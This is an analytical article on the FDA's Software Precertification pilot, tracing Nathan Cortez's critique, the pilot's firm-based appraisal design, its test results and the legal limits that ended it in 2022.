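# Nathan Cortez on the FDA's Software Precertification Pilot and Regulatory Experiments

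## The FDA's review of medical software and the three changes Cortez identified

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ran the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, from 2017 to 2022. The FDA decides which medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Since the 1980s it has largely reviewed medical software product by product, like any other device. In Pre-Cert it tried examining the company instead. A developer with good enough software practices could bring some products to market with a shorter review or none.

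Nathan Cortez, a law professor at Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas, assessed the pilot and the wider plan behind it in *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* (2019). He regarded the plan as a set of regulatory experiments, in which an agency departs from its usual rules to learn whether something else works better. According to SMU, Cortez teaches administrative law and food and drug law, and practised law at Arnold & Porter in Washington before joining the university in 2007.

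Cortez had criticized the FDA's handling of software for some time. In *The Mobile Health Revolution?* (2014), he argued that health apps would reach their potential only with meaningful oversight. In his view, the FDA failed to provide that oversight because it relied on guidance documents, which state an agency's current thinking but bind neither the public nor the agency. In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), he argued more generally that an agency that responds to a new technology with informal warnings can get stuck relying on them for years, usually until a tragedy or some other massive failure revives interest in regulation.

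### Device classes and routes to market

Congress created the present framework in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. Before that, the FDA had little legal authority over devices. Jeske and Joyce (2026) note in *Regulating Medical Devices* that the agency reviewed a device before sale only if it had classified the device as a drug, as it did with contact lenses, bone cement and pregnancy test kits.

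The statute defines a device as any product, other than a drug, that its maker intends to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The definition covers toothbrushes, pacemakers and a good deal of software. Software that performs a medical purpose such as diagnosis, without being part of a hardware device, is called software as a medical device (SaMD).

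The FDA examines riskier devices more closely before sale, a process called premarket review, and Cortez describes three risk classes. Makers of most Class I devices, which carry the lowest risk, do not have to notify the FDA. The maker of a Class II device, which carries moderate risk, generally files a notice under section 510(k) of the statute to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market. If the FDA agrees, the device has 510(k) clearance. Cortez calls the notice relatively cursory and says the FDA generally accepts it. Class III devices carry high risk and generally need premarket approval, which typically requires clinical trials.

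A 510(k) notice must compare a new device with an older one. If no comparable device exists, the law places the new one in Class III by default, however low its risk. De Novo classification, which dates from 1997, lets the FDA assign a new type of low- or moderate-risk device to a lower class and allow it onto the market. Jeske and Joyce count 448 devices that took this route between 1998 and 2024, far fewer than went through 510(k).

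This system was not a demanding test of evidence even before Pre-Cert. In *A "DESI" for Devices?*, the health law scholar Matthew Herder and Cortez (2022) point out that the vast majority of devices since 1976 have reached the market through substantial equivalence. The FDA in effect infers that the new device is safe and effective from clinical experience with the old one. In several high-profile cases, devices that entered this way later proved to carry significant risks.

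### Why software fits the framework badly

The FDA classifies a device as it is when the maker submits it, but software developers correct faults and add functions after release. For Cortez, the central difficulty was that software changes quickly and often, while the classifications are far less fluid.

The burden falls mostly after clearance. A manufacturer must file a new 510(k) notice when it changes a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A hardware manufacturer may have to decide whether a change meets that standard only every few years, but an app developer may have to decide with every release, even when no new notice is needed. An update can also change a product's legal status. A program that only logs a user's exercise is outside the FDA's jurisdiction, but it becomes a device if its developer adds a function that turns the user's own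 data into a diagnosis.

The FDA had known about the problem for thirty years by the time of the pilot. In 1987 it published a draft policy on software, partly because the first software-operated radiation machines had killed several patients. Computers spread through medicine over the next eighteen years, but by Cortez's account the FDA kept relying on the draft without finalising it, then withdrew it in 2005 without replacing it.

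The FDA then issued guidance on mobile medical apps, in draft in 2011 and in final form in 2013. It said which apps it would regulate and which lay outside its authority. It also described a middle group of apps that met the legal definition of a device but for which it would use enforcement discretion, meaning that it would choose not to enforce requirements that still applied. Cortez thought this evaded the hard cases, since some of the most provocative products, such as apps that automate a clinician's diagnostic tasks, were in or near that group. The FDA still strongly recommended that developers of apps in the middle group follow its quality rules.

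Cortez and two other law professors, Nicolas Terry of Indiana University and I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard, gave some figures on the scale of the mismatch in an August 2017 blog post, *Questions About The FDA's New Framework For Digital Health*. They reported that the FDA had cleared around 100 mobile health apps by 2013, and that a 2016 report counted 36 products cleared that year. About 165,000 health-related apps were available for Apple and Android devices in 2016.

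The 165,000 apps include calorie counters and appointment reminders that the FDA has no power or no wish to review, so the gap does not show how many apps escaped a review they should have had. Still, a person who downloads a health app has almost certainly chosen one that the FDA never reviewed. But in SMU's *Booming mobile health app market needs robust FDA oversight*, a press release about an article he wrote with Cohen and the physician Aaron Kesselheim, Cortez said that most consumers take an app's claims at face value and believe that a trusted retailer would carry only apps the FDA had reviewed.

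Cortez, Terry and Cohen describe how less scrupulous developers responded to the uncertainty by calling their apps "recreational" or "informational" to avoid FDA oversight, while more careful ones delayed or shelved products. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, filled part of the gap by bringing cases against app makers that claimed without adequate evidence that their products could detect melanoma, measure blood pressure or treat attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. However, such cases come after the product is on sale and do not replace comprehensive screening.

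### The 2017 Digital Health Innovation Action Plan

Before Scott Gottlieb, a physician, became FDA commissioner in 2017, he had criticised how the agency regulated digital health. He wrote in 2014 that the risk of unwieldy FDA regulation led companies to dumb down their smartphones, and in 2015 that even the agency's supposedly light touch was too heavy.

Gottlieb (2017) gave his first outline in June, in *Fostering Medical Innovation*. He said the FDA was considering a third-party certification programme, in which a body outside the government would approve companies or products. That body might assess whether a company consistently designed, tested and maintained its software well. Lower-risk products could then go on sale without premarket review, and higher-risk ones after a streamlined review. Data from products in use might later support new functions. Gottlieb contrasted this "firm-based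 approach" with the traditional product-based one, and expected it to let developers release new and updated software faster while the FDA concentrated its resources elsewhere.

On 27 July the agency published the Digital Health Innovation Action Plan and opened the pilot. Under the plan, the FDA would issue new guidance, in part to implement the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that took some health software out of the definition of a device. It would also hire more staff with digital expertise and develop Pre-Cert. In *FDA Releases Details and Timelines in Its Digital Health Innovation Action Plan* (2017), the law firm Covington described the pilot as a first step, in which nine companies would help the agency work out criteria and a structure for the full programme. By the end of the year the FDA had picked the nine companies, and Gottlieb had announced three further guidance documents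 in a *Statement from FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb, M.D.* (2017).

The June outline raised the possibility of outside certifiers. In July, Gottlieb (2017) did not mention them in *FDA Announces New Steps to Empower Consumers and Advance Digital Healthcare*. He described the FDA itself reviewing a company's systems for software design, validation and maintenance, and then deciding whether to precertify the company. This difference affects how much readers can rely on one of the three changes Cortez identified.

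### From products to firms, and the other two changes

In the 2019 article, Cortez identifies three shifts: from premarket to postmarket scrutiny, from products to firms, and from centralised government review to decentralised non-government review. He writes that all three depart from longstanding precedents for drugs and devices.

In their 2017 blog post, Cortez, Terry and Cohen named only two changes, the move to postmarket review and the move to independent certifiers. They described the precertification of companies as the core of the pilot but did not count it as a separate change. Cortez was counting it separately by October 2018, when he presented the project at a conference at American University. The longer list is better because who conducts a review is independent of what they review. The FDA can inspect companies with its own staff, as Gottlieb proposed in July 2017, and outsiders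 can review individual products, as some have done since the 1990s.

The plan would shift much of the work of establishing that a product is safe and effective from premarket review to postmarket oversight, meaning monitoring and enforcement after the product goes on sale. In his 2018 conference summary, Cortez describes the FDA as exempting lower-risk digital products from premarket review and saving that review for riskier ones. Companies could support new functions with real-world evidence, which is drawn from routine use, such as health records or insurance claims. Herder and Cortez compare the result to a conditional or phased authorisation, in which the company may sell the device with the expectation that later evidence might confirm that it works.

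This is the least novel of the changes. Herder and Cortez say it mirrors the FDA's "lifecycle" approach to drugs, which they say grew gradually out of the HIV/AIDS crisis of the 1980s. It wasn't a complete break for devices either, since companies already sold most Class I products without notifying the agency. But the precedent from drugs is discouraging, because follow-up studies regularly take years and the FDA rarely threatens fines or withdrawal when a company is late with them.

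**Products to firms.** Herder and Cortez call firm-level review "unique" because centralised examination of each product had guided FDA regulation for roughly a century. The agency already required manufacturers to follow quality standards when designing and making devices, but companies that met them still had to put each new product through whatever review its class required. Under Pre-Cert, a good assessment of the company would replace some or all of that review.

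Evaluating the company suits software because the judgement still applies when the company releases a new version, and it can cover products that do not yet exist. Cortez notes that the FDA meant to extend the idea to artificial intelligence, so that certified companies could make minor changes to a device without a submission each time. The approach relies on inferring a product's quality from the company's. Careful testing makes coding errors less likely, but a well-run developer can still build an app on a mistaken medical premise, and an inspection of its software practices might not reveal the mistake.

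Cortez connects the change from government to non-government review with the old observation that the FDA lacks the expertise and resources to review sophisticated medical software in depth. Herder and Cortez also call outside certification unique, though their chapter describes two partial precedents. In 1966 the FDA contracted with the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council to judge the effectiveness of older drugs, which eventually numbered about 3,400. Since a pilot in 1996, the agency has also accredited outside bodies to review certain 510(k) notices. Eight were accredited when Herder and Cortez wrote, and companies made little use of them, even though the FDA granted clearance 29 percent faster on their recommendation.

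In both programmes the outsiders gave recommendations and the FDA made the decision. The certifiers in Gottlieb's June outline would have had more power, because their approval could itself have let a lower-risk product skip premarket review. They would also have assessed a firm's compliance rather than its individual products. In the conference summary, Cortez singles out this combination of outside certifiers and firm-level review as "a genuine innovation at the agency". That narrower claim holds up better than the claim that outside review itself was new. But it describes an intention, and by July 2017 Gottlieb was already presenting the pilot as something the FDA would run with its own reviewers.

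### An experiment that needs evaluating

Cortez was open to the FDA trying something new. In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, he had advised agencies that feared regulating too early, or wrongly, to experiment with timing rules and alternative means of enforcement, and he said in 2018 that he had spent years pushing Congress and the FDA to think creatively about digital health. His main argument in the 2019 article is that the experiments themselves need to be evaluated. The FDA could spend years diligently checking whether individual apps work without learning whether firm-level review lets more bad apps through than product-level review did.

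The history of the 1987 draft strengthens the case for this demand. The FDA adopted the draft as a provisional policy and kept it for eighteen years, while the technology it was meant to govern changed almost beyond recognition. In *The Mobile Health Revolution?*, Cortez proposed a "feedback loop" in which the FDA would look for the shortcomings of its past policies and correct them. A pilot is a natural opportunity to do this, provided the agency decides what would count as failure and collects the information that could reveal it. In 2017 Cortez, Terry and Cohen wrote that the big question was whether the experiment would produce evidence that potential users could rely on.

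## How the pilot reviewed companies and what its tests found

The FDA gave its fullest account of how it would review companies in the third draft of its plan, the Working Model, *Software Precertification Program* (2019). The agency had published the first draft in April 2018 and revised it after public comments. Joining the programme would be voluntary. Products would still have to meet the existing legal standard, a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but the FDA would collect some of the evidence earlier, from the company, and some later, once the products were in use.

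Under the proposed plan, the FDA would appraise the company, sort each product by risk, give the riskier products a shortened review, and monitor products after sale. The FDA did not plan to precertify any companies during its 2019 tests.

### The Excellence Appraisal

In the first part, the Excellence Appraisal, a team would spend two to five days examining how a company builds and maintains its software. The company would choose which business unit the team examined. The FDA wanted evidence on five principles: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity, and a "proactive culture", by which it meant looking for problems and learning from how people use the company's products. It divided the work into twelve areas, including risk management, testing, control of software changes and oversight of contractors.

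In the appraisal, which the FDA did not intend as an audit, each company would pick its own key performance indicators (KPIs), the measures by which it tracks its work, and show that it acted on them. One of the FDA's examples was the number of old bugs that return after an update, which directly reflects how well a company controls changes. Another was the ratio of positive to negative user sentiment after a new feature. The FDA noted that the second measure served the business goal of getting more people to use the software. But an app can please its users and still give them bad medical advice, so a measure like this is weak evidence of safety. The FDA planned to collect summaries of the KPIs periodically, perhaps every quarter, and did not intend to publish individual companies' results.

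A company that did well on all five principles but had a limited track record would reach Level 1 and could sell certain lower-risk software without premarket review. Even a company that had never delivered a software product could qualify for Level 1 if it had the right systems. Level 2 required a proven record and extended the exemption to some moderate-risk software.

The Working Model also brought back outside appraisers, though in a smaller role than Gottlieb had first suggested. FDA staff would lead the appraisals in 2019. Later, accredited outside bodies might appraise companies and report their findings to the FDA, which would use them in its own decisions. This is closer to the existing outside review of 510(k) notices than to a system in which a private certifier can clear a product for sale.

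### Sorting products by risk

The FDA sorted products by risk, using a scale from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The scale runs from Type I, the lowest risk, to Type IV. A product's type depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output matters to decisions about care.

| What the software does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
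|---|---|---|---|
| Informs care | Type I | Type I | Type II |
| Drives care | Type I | Type II | Type III |
| Treats or diagnoses | Type II | Type III | Type IV |

Software "drives" management if, for instance, it helps triage patients or identifies early signs of disease. It "informs" management if it only sets out options or gathers relevant information. The company would determine the type itself, and an FDA team would check it.

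### A skin-lesion app on the two routes

Suppose a company develops an app that analyses a photograph and tells a doctor whether a skin lesion is melanoma, and no comparable product is on the market.

On the ordinary route, the company files a De Novo request with its clinical data and software documentation. If the FDA agrees that the risk is moderate and manageable, it places the app in Class II and sets special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device. Competitors can then seek 510(k) clearance by comparing their apps with the first one. When the company later changes its app, it has to decide whether it needs a new 510(k) notice. According to the FDA's legal plan for the pilot, *Software Precertification Program: Regulatory Framework* (2019), it probably does not need one if the change only strengthens a safeguard that already works.

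Under Pre-Cert, the FDA appraises the company first. Melanoma can kill and may need urgent treatment, so an app that diagnoses it is probably Type IV. At either level of precertification, the company would need a streamlined review for the first release and every major change, but not for minor changes.

The company would submit much less paperwork for this app, because reviewers would not ask for documents about its general development process, which the appraisal had covered. It would still have to provide most of the clinical evidence. Reviewers would examine that evidence along with the app's algorithm, its particular hazards and security threats, and its instructions for users. They might do this partly by watching a demonstration or looking through test logs with the company. The FDA hoped this process would lead to faster decisions, but it expected the length of a review to depend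 on the amount and complexity of the clinical data.

The result depends largely on how the company describes the product. If the company says the app only picks out early signs of melanoma for a doctor to investigate, the app counts as driving clinical management instead of diagnosing, and drops to Type III. A second app from the same company that helps people with mild eczema use their creams safely would be Type I and a candidate for sale without premarket review. The FDA would know about that app through the company's appraisal, a short product description and any data that came in after launch, so the argument about judging companies matters most for products like this one.

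Before launch, the company would agree with the FDA on a plan for monitoring the product. The plan would normally cover patients' health, users' experience and the software's reliability, and the FDA would mostly see trends and summaries instead of raw data. In the agency's example, a company makes software that detects disease on medical scans. It tracks how often radiologists reject the software's findings, sees the rate rise, traces the problem to a defect and issues an update.

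The skin app's maker could do the same with lesions that the app classifies as melanoma but a biopsy shows to be harmless. This kind of monitoring is much better at catching false alarms than missed disease, which is the more dangerous error. If the app classifies a melanoma as harmless, the doctor may not order a biopsy, and the mistake might not appear in routine data for months or years.

Precertification would not last indefinitely. A company could face another appraisal if it merged with another, moved into a new clinical field, had a recurring safety problem or repeatedly failed streamlined review.

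### The arguments for and against judging companies

Three FDA officials argued for the change in the medical journal JAMA. In *FDA Regulation of Mobile Medical Apps*, Shuren, Patel and Gottlieb (2018) wrote that Congress had designed the 1976 framework for hardware, and that software developers may change a product every few weeks to months. Jeffrey Shuren ran the FDA's device centre and Bakul Patel led its digital health work.

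They also argued that product review yields less information about software than about a device such as an artificial heart valve. The FDA can learn a lot about a valve from its design and from laboratory tests. The valve's effect on blood flow is easy to measure, and what the agency learns about one valve helps it judge the next. But they said reviewers learn "little to nothing" about software from reading its code alone, its effect on patients may be indirect, and knowledge about one program generally does not carry over to another with the same use. They noted that developers can, however, fix faults quickly through updates, and concluded that the traditional approach could hold back useful software while giving patients limited protection.

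The point about speed is strong, but the point about knowledge helps their case less than it seems to. If experience with one program is weak evidence about another program with the same use, then a company's success with its first app is also limited evidence about its second. And because people can learn little from reading code, there is reason to test software on patients rather than examine the developer.

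In the Fortune article *Mobile Health Apps Get An FDA Push*, Leaf (2018) interpreted the officials as seeking assurance of safety but not efficacy. The officials actually wrote that they wanted greater assurance of both, but Leaf's interpretation shows how easily people could read a lighter review as a lower standard.

The fullest early criticism came from Theodore Lee of Yale and Aaron Kesselheim, the physician who had earlier written about health apps with Cortez. In *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Precertification Pilot Program for Digital Health Software*, Lee and Kesselheim (2018) accepted that access and innovation were worthy goals, but feared that developers would have less reason to study a product before patients relied on it. Healio's *Experts express concerns about FDA precertification program for health apps* (2018) reports that they also conceded that the FDA could not keep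 reviewing every app as it was constantly revised. Monitoring could reduce the risk, but the FDA has less power to enforce deadlines for collecting data once a product is in wide use. Doctors and patients might also assume that a precertified company's product had been rigorously studied.

Lee and Kesselheim's central objection was that a company can follow best practices for testing software "but still develop products that prove to be unsafe". The law firm Covington quotes this in *What physicians are reading about digital health* (2018) and reports a study they cited of 117 apps intended to treat depression. Only 12 of the apps offered support based on accepted standards of care, and those 12 followed the standards inconsistently.

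The depression study suggests that apps in at least one field often had a weak medical basis, which good engineering would not fix. It does not show that well-run companies make bad apps, because it did not sort the apps by how well their developers worked. Lee and Kesselheim wanted companies, whatever their internal processes, to study at some point the safety and effectiveness of any software that claims to diagnose or treat disease. They favoured prospective trials as well as monitoring.

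Their commentary appeared on 10 April 2018, about two weeks before the first draft of the Working Model. The 2019 version partly addresses their objection, because a product in streamlined review would still need clinical results, but it does not address the objection for products that skip review.

Academics or hospitals could evaluate those products instead. Seth Martin, a Johns Hopkins cardiologist who was impressed by the FDA's approach, told Healio that academic medicine was best placed to lead on judging clinical value. Covington describes a proposal by the physician Andrew Auerbach and two colleagues for hospital committees to vet digital tools, much as existing committees vet drugs. Neither approach would do much to help a patient who downloads an app at home. PsychiatryOnline reported that the American Psychiatric Association was among the groups worried that the new model would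 benefit companies more than patients.

Cortez's demand that the FDA evaluate the experiment itself suits this disagreement, because much of it depends on how well a company's quality predicts the quality of its next product. That is a factual question, and the FDA had a chance to answer it.

### How the FDA designed its tests

The nine pilot companies were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. They agreed to give the FDA access to their software measures and quality systems and to host site visits. Other companies volunteered as test cases in 2019.

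The FDA's *Software Precertification Program: 2019 Test Plan* described two tests of whether an appraisal and a streamlined review together gave as good a basis for a decision as the traditional process.

In the first, retrospective test, FDA staff would take a complete submission that the agency had already reviewed and extract only the parts that a streamlined review would include. Reviewers would note what else they needed to reach a decision. Staff would then check whether an appraisal of the company would have supplied that information.

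The second test was prospective. The FDA would appraise a volunteer company, which would then file an ordinary De Novo request or 510(k) notice. Staff would assemble a mock Pre-Cert package from this material and mask the rest. A separate team would judge whether the package was sufficient and could ask to unmask particular items. The official marketing decision would rest on the full submission, not the mock review.

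The masking was a good feature because it let the FDA see which missing documents reviewers wanted. The standard for success was much weaker. The FDA would consider the model confirmed once its framework "remains static over multiple premarket submissions", but a framework can stop changing and still let bad products through. The agency also wrote in advance that by the end of the plan it "will have demonstrated" that the new process met the legal requirements, which left little room to conclude that it didn't.

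### Early results

In a mid-year update, the FDA (2019) said it had finished the retrospective test and that reviewers generally said they could reach a decision from the mock material. It concluded that the appraisal summary and the streamlined package together could be enough for a premarket review.

This evidence was weaker than it sounds because the FDA had not appraised the makers of the products under review. Instead, its staff wrote a mock appraisal summary based on public comments and visits to the pilot companies, and gave it to the reviewers. The test could show whether reviewers were comfortable working with such a summary, but not whether a real appraisal would have separated good products from bad ones. The FDA also didn't say in the update how many submissions it had used or how often the mock decisions matched the originals.

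By then the FDA was also carrying out real appraisals, which took three or four days. Each team included at least a software expert, a clinician, and specialists in premarket review, compliance and business operations. The agency said these appraisals gave a comprehensive view of a company's capabilities. But in *U.S. FDA Update* (2019), slides for an international meeting that September, Shuren said the FDA needed to conduct and evaluate more appraisals before it could reach firm conclusions.

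The difficulties were clearer a year later, when the FDA reported on its comparison of mock packages with full submissions in *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020). Information from the appraisals gave reviewers useful context. But reviewers varied in which masked items they needed to reach a result comparable to ordinary review, and the FDA was still trying to find out why. It said the documents connecting a product's clinical evaluation to its intended use and performance were essential.

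The FDA also found that companies had many measures of user experience and product performance, and some measures of how quickly they dealt with safety risks. It had more trouble finding measures of health benefit, which was a problem because the programme relied on data from products in use to confirm that they worked. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Pre-Cert Program Update* pointed out that the agency had not made clear how many companies, or what kinds, it had included in the tests.

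### The 2022 findings

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 with a final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*. Few products had been available for testing, partly because the law limited the number of participants and the route to market the FDA could use. The agency said its De Novo-based approach had not been the best way to test the model.

The FDA collected 250 key performance indicators (KPIs) and metrics from site visits, appraisals, a public workshop, public comments and published research. It grouped the common KPIs into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing (checks that a change hasn't broken something that worked before), releases, rollbacks, services and security. The list helps describe how a software company works, and the FDA found that it learned more from such data than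 from written procedures alone. But no category is specifically about diagnostic accuracy or patients' health. The maker of a skin app could score well on most of them even if its algorithm missed melanomas.

A basic flaw in the appraisals was that the FDA had not set the criteria or KPIs before the first ones. It did not want to constrain the design too early and hoped to learn which criteria to use. This was reasonable for exploration, but it meant the results were not specific enough to inform regulatory decisions. The FDA said it would have to define the elements in advance if it ever used appraisals routinely, and suggested using specially trained teams to make them consistent.

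The final report was also less favourable about the retrospective test than the 2019 update had been. The FDA said that high-level summaries of an appraisal "prompted more questions than they answered", especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal at first hand. It thought reviewers should receive either a bare statement that the company was precertified, which they would accept without further examination, or a detailed report to study alongside the product. The two accounts are compatible, since a reviewer may be able to reach a decision and still have doubts about the material, but the 2019 update did not mention that the summaries were a problem.

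The most important finding was that company appraisals could not fully replace reviews of individual products. The FDA concluded that a company could submit information about its development process once for several products instead of resubmitting it for each one. But appraisals could not replace product-specific clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices, and these reviews were particularly valuable for novel and higher-risk devices. The FDA was not ready to identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

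This supports a modest version of the case for judging companies. The skin app could still have had roughly the review that the Working Model proposed, with less repeated paperwork and a full look at the clinical data. The eczema app could not yet have gone on sale based on an appraisal of its maker. On that point, the FDA had come close to Lee and Kesselheim's 2018 position.

The FDA reached its conclusion without measuring how often good companies make bad products. In an appendix, it listed the fundamental premises behind its work on appraisals. The first, which the critics had disputed, was that consistent and rigorous development processes result in safe and effective software.

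## Legal authority and accountability

Even if the FDA had shown that good companies reliably make good software, it would have needed legal power to act on that finding. In August 2017, about three weeks after the pilot opened, Cortez, Terry and Cohen already doubted that it had this power. They wrote in *Questions About The FDA's New Framework For Digital Health* that the 21st Century Cures Act, then eight months old, did not seem to support the changes Gottlieb had announced.

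### What Congress left out of the Cures Act

An earlier House version of the Act did include such a power. Its July text (Congress, 2015) would have allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services, whose department includes the FDA, to "implement a new framework for the regulation of software". It listed areas the Secretary might reconsider, including standards for developing and testing software, quality systems, modifications, and reports of harm after sale. Pre-Cert later touched on all of these. The Secretary could also have changed the rules by publishing a proposed order and then a final one, without the usual rulemaking procedure.

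Congress left this power out of the final Act and focused on which software counts as a device. It excluded software for administration, healthy lifestyles and patient records, and some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA can regulate excluded software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, but only after a notice-and-comment procedure. Congress also repeated its instruction that the FDA use the "least burdensome" standards necessary when reviewing devices, and consider postmarket information. This instruction gave the plan some support but did not create a new way to review software.

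The missing clause is weak evidence by itself, because legislators drop provisions for many reasons and the FDA might already have had enough power. The 1976 framework is a bigger difficulty, because it makes a device's filing requirements depend largely on the device's class, regardless of how good the maker is. Cortez noted that the FDA was departing from its own precedents, which an agency may do, but an agency cannot cancel a filing duty that Congress imposed.

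Cortez, Terry and Cohen therefore expected the FDA to rely on nonbinding guidance, an approach that Gottlieb himself had criticised as weak. The agency can announce that it will not enforce a requirement, as it did for some apps in 2013 and for TEMPO, a later pilot described in Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025). But the requirement is still law, and a later commissioner can enforce it again.

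### Objections from a supporter and from the Senate

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, made the most detailed legal objection, although he liked the programme and wanted the FDA to expand it. He wrote to Bakul Patel in July 2018 as general counsel of the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group. His firm published extracts in *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in "Industry Lawyer"*.

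Thompson argued that Pre-Cert went beyond the FDA's powers to classify devices, handle 510(k) notices, require surveillance after sale and enforce the law. He expected the agency to argue that precertification was a new form of 510(k), or that the FDA could make the 510(k) process optional. He thought neither argument had legal merit.

He also pointed out that the FDA's inspectors may check whether a company complies with the statute, but may not go through its financial, pricing, personnel or research records. This limit matters for a programme that judges a company's culture. The FDA later held sessions with customer service and human resources staff as part of its work on appraisals, which it could do because the companies had volunteered. Thompson compared statutes to contracts, which people need "for when things go sideways". If a precertified company had stopped cooperating after a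 safety problem, the agency might have had no right to make it continue.

In October 2018 three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, also questioned the FDA's authority. According to MedTech Dive, they worried that the programme was open to companies with no experience of medical devices and that outside organisations might carry out the assessments. They also raised concerns about the agency's funding. Companies pay the FDA fees when they submit devices for review, so fewer submissions could mean less money for the staff who oversee those devices.

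### The De Novo solution

The FDA announced in January 2019 that it would run the pilot through De Novo classification. In a statement quoted in MobiHealthNews' *FDA looks to De Novo pathway model as it unveils updates*, Gottlieb said that working within current authorities was the most efficient way to test the programme. But Steve Silverman, a former compliance director at the FDA's device centre, writes in *Digital Health Precertification* that the agency tied the pilot to De Novo in response to the senators' letter.

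The letter may have influenced the FDA's choice of route, but the agency had already decided to stay within its existing powers. Patel had said so at an industry conference in September 2018, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in "Top Democrats Question FDA Pre-Cert Program Safety"*.

The statute requires a De Novo request to contain certain information. The FDA reasoned in its 2019 framework that it could take part of this information from its records of the company's appraisal. The company would submit the rest and certify that it still followed the processes the FDA had examined.

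De Novo also let the FDA write special controls for a new type of device, which could include parts of the appraisal or a requirement to collect data after sale. If the controls addressed the risks of a later change and the software's intended use stayed the same, the company could make that change without a new 510(k) notice.

Thompson told MedTech Dive that this approach appeared to ease his concern about overreach. He was not sure the FDA would follow it, though, because the agency's four planning documents were hard to reconcile. He also thought few companies would be interested, because De Novo covers only "a very small slice" of medical software.

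The solution also left out the most radical part of the plan, which was to let precertified companies release products like the eczema app without review. Every product in the pilot still needed a De Novo request or a 510(k) notice. The FDA acknowledged in 2019 that it might need legislation to allow release without review.

### How the law shaped the pilot

In its 2022 report, the FDA described how far its legal position had narrowed the pilot, and it linked the number of participants to the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under that law, an agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. The pilot had nine companies, and the FDA could legally have run a larger one with that approval.

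The 2015 House bill would have exempted voluntarily provided information from the Paperwork Reduction Act. The FDA was still citing the act's ten-person rule in 2022, so it had not benefited from such an exemption.

The FDA also could not make participants provide information beyond what existing law required. They volunteered a good deal, but the agency struggled to combine it into a consistent method that it could repeat across companies.

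Special controls caused a different problem, because they apply to a type of device, not just its first maker. If the FDA had authorised the melanoma app through De Novo and required its maker to report regularly on how often biopsies contradicted the app, any competitor that later sought 510(k) clearance by comparison with that app would have had to meet the same requirement, even if it had never joined the pilot. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, lists this among the main obstacles to a successful test. The FDA could not limit a trial rule to volunteers, and it could not easily withdraw the rule if the trial went badly, because the agency describes device classifications as hard to amend.

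The FDA concluded that its model was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities", which largely confirmed the 2017 objection. But legal limits do not explain all of the pilot's weaknesses, since no statute stopped the FDA from setting its appraisal criteria in advance or saying how many submissions it had tested.

Thompson felt vindicated. He thought the FDA had wasted time and resources on a programme it should have known was not feasible (Al-Faruque, 2022, *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*). He also blamed the industry for cheering it on. He is right that the FDA had ample warning. But the agency said in 2019 that the pilot was partly meant to show whether it should seek new powers, and it could find out without them whether appraisals gave reviewers useful information.

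### Chien's defence of policy pilots

Colleen Chien, a law professor at Santa Clara University, argues that agencies do not generally need permission from Congress to experiment, though the FDA's experience might suggest otherwise. In *Rigorous Policy Pilots*, Chien (2019) defines such a pilot as a temporary change in law or policy that an agency makes to learn from it, using well-designed methods. She finds that pilots are presumptively legal, and that experimenting does not in itself create special procedural or substantive hurdles. Voluntary pilots, and those that only vary an agency's internal processes, are unlikely to be controversial. She thinks courts would probably uphold even pilots that treat similar people differently, including at random, if the pilots advance learning.

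Chien's argument covers the tests the FDA ran, because companies volunteered for them and the mock reviews did not determine any regulatory outcome. It does not resolve the legal problem with the full programme, which would have let companies skip a filing that the statute requires. That would be just as doubtful in a permanent programme as in an experiment. Chien's steps for designing a pilot include considering the agency's existing authority, which is where Pre-Cert ran into difficulty.

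In *How Federal Agencies Have Used Rigorous Policy Pilots to Learn* (2019), she also supports streamlining the Paperwork Reduction Act's requirements to make pilots easier to run. That could have let Pre-Cert include a larger and more varied group of companies.

### What to ask of Congress

Silverman, who now advises medical product companies, wants to revive Pre-Cert with Congress involved. He thinks the pilot faltered because the FDA consulted industry and patient groups but neglected Congress, the only body that could give it the authority it needed. He says the agency has passed responsibility for the idea to the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a private organisation that the FDA sponsors. He wants the FDA to lead that work visibly and to consult Congress while the programme is still being redesigned. He did not expect quick results, because other device legislation came first.

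Cortez's diagnosis is mostly persuasive, but he overstates it when he writes that Congress did not know about the pilot. He cites a letter from three senators who knew about it and objected. The FDA had to answer their objections as well as get Congress's attention.

Lenz points out that the FDA's 2022 report gives no details of the framework a new law should create. In 2019, Jeffrey Shuren had suggested that Congress give the agency broader and more flexible powers, an idea he called "Regulatory Legos". Thompson told Al-Faruque that the report seemed similar to Shuren's idea and that he feared a request for "unbridled power". He thought the agency could do much under existing law, and pointed to a 2019 FDA paper on artificial intelligence. Under that paper's approach, a company would agree with the FDA in advance on how an algorithm could change and how the company would test each change.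 Thompson said the agency had already approved several products this way.

Congress wrote a version of this approach into law in December 2022, three months after the pilot ended. The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" for a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make changes consistent with it without filing a new 510(k) notice or, for a high-risk device, a supplement to its premarket approval. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements for the changes.

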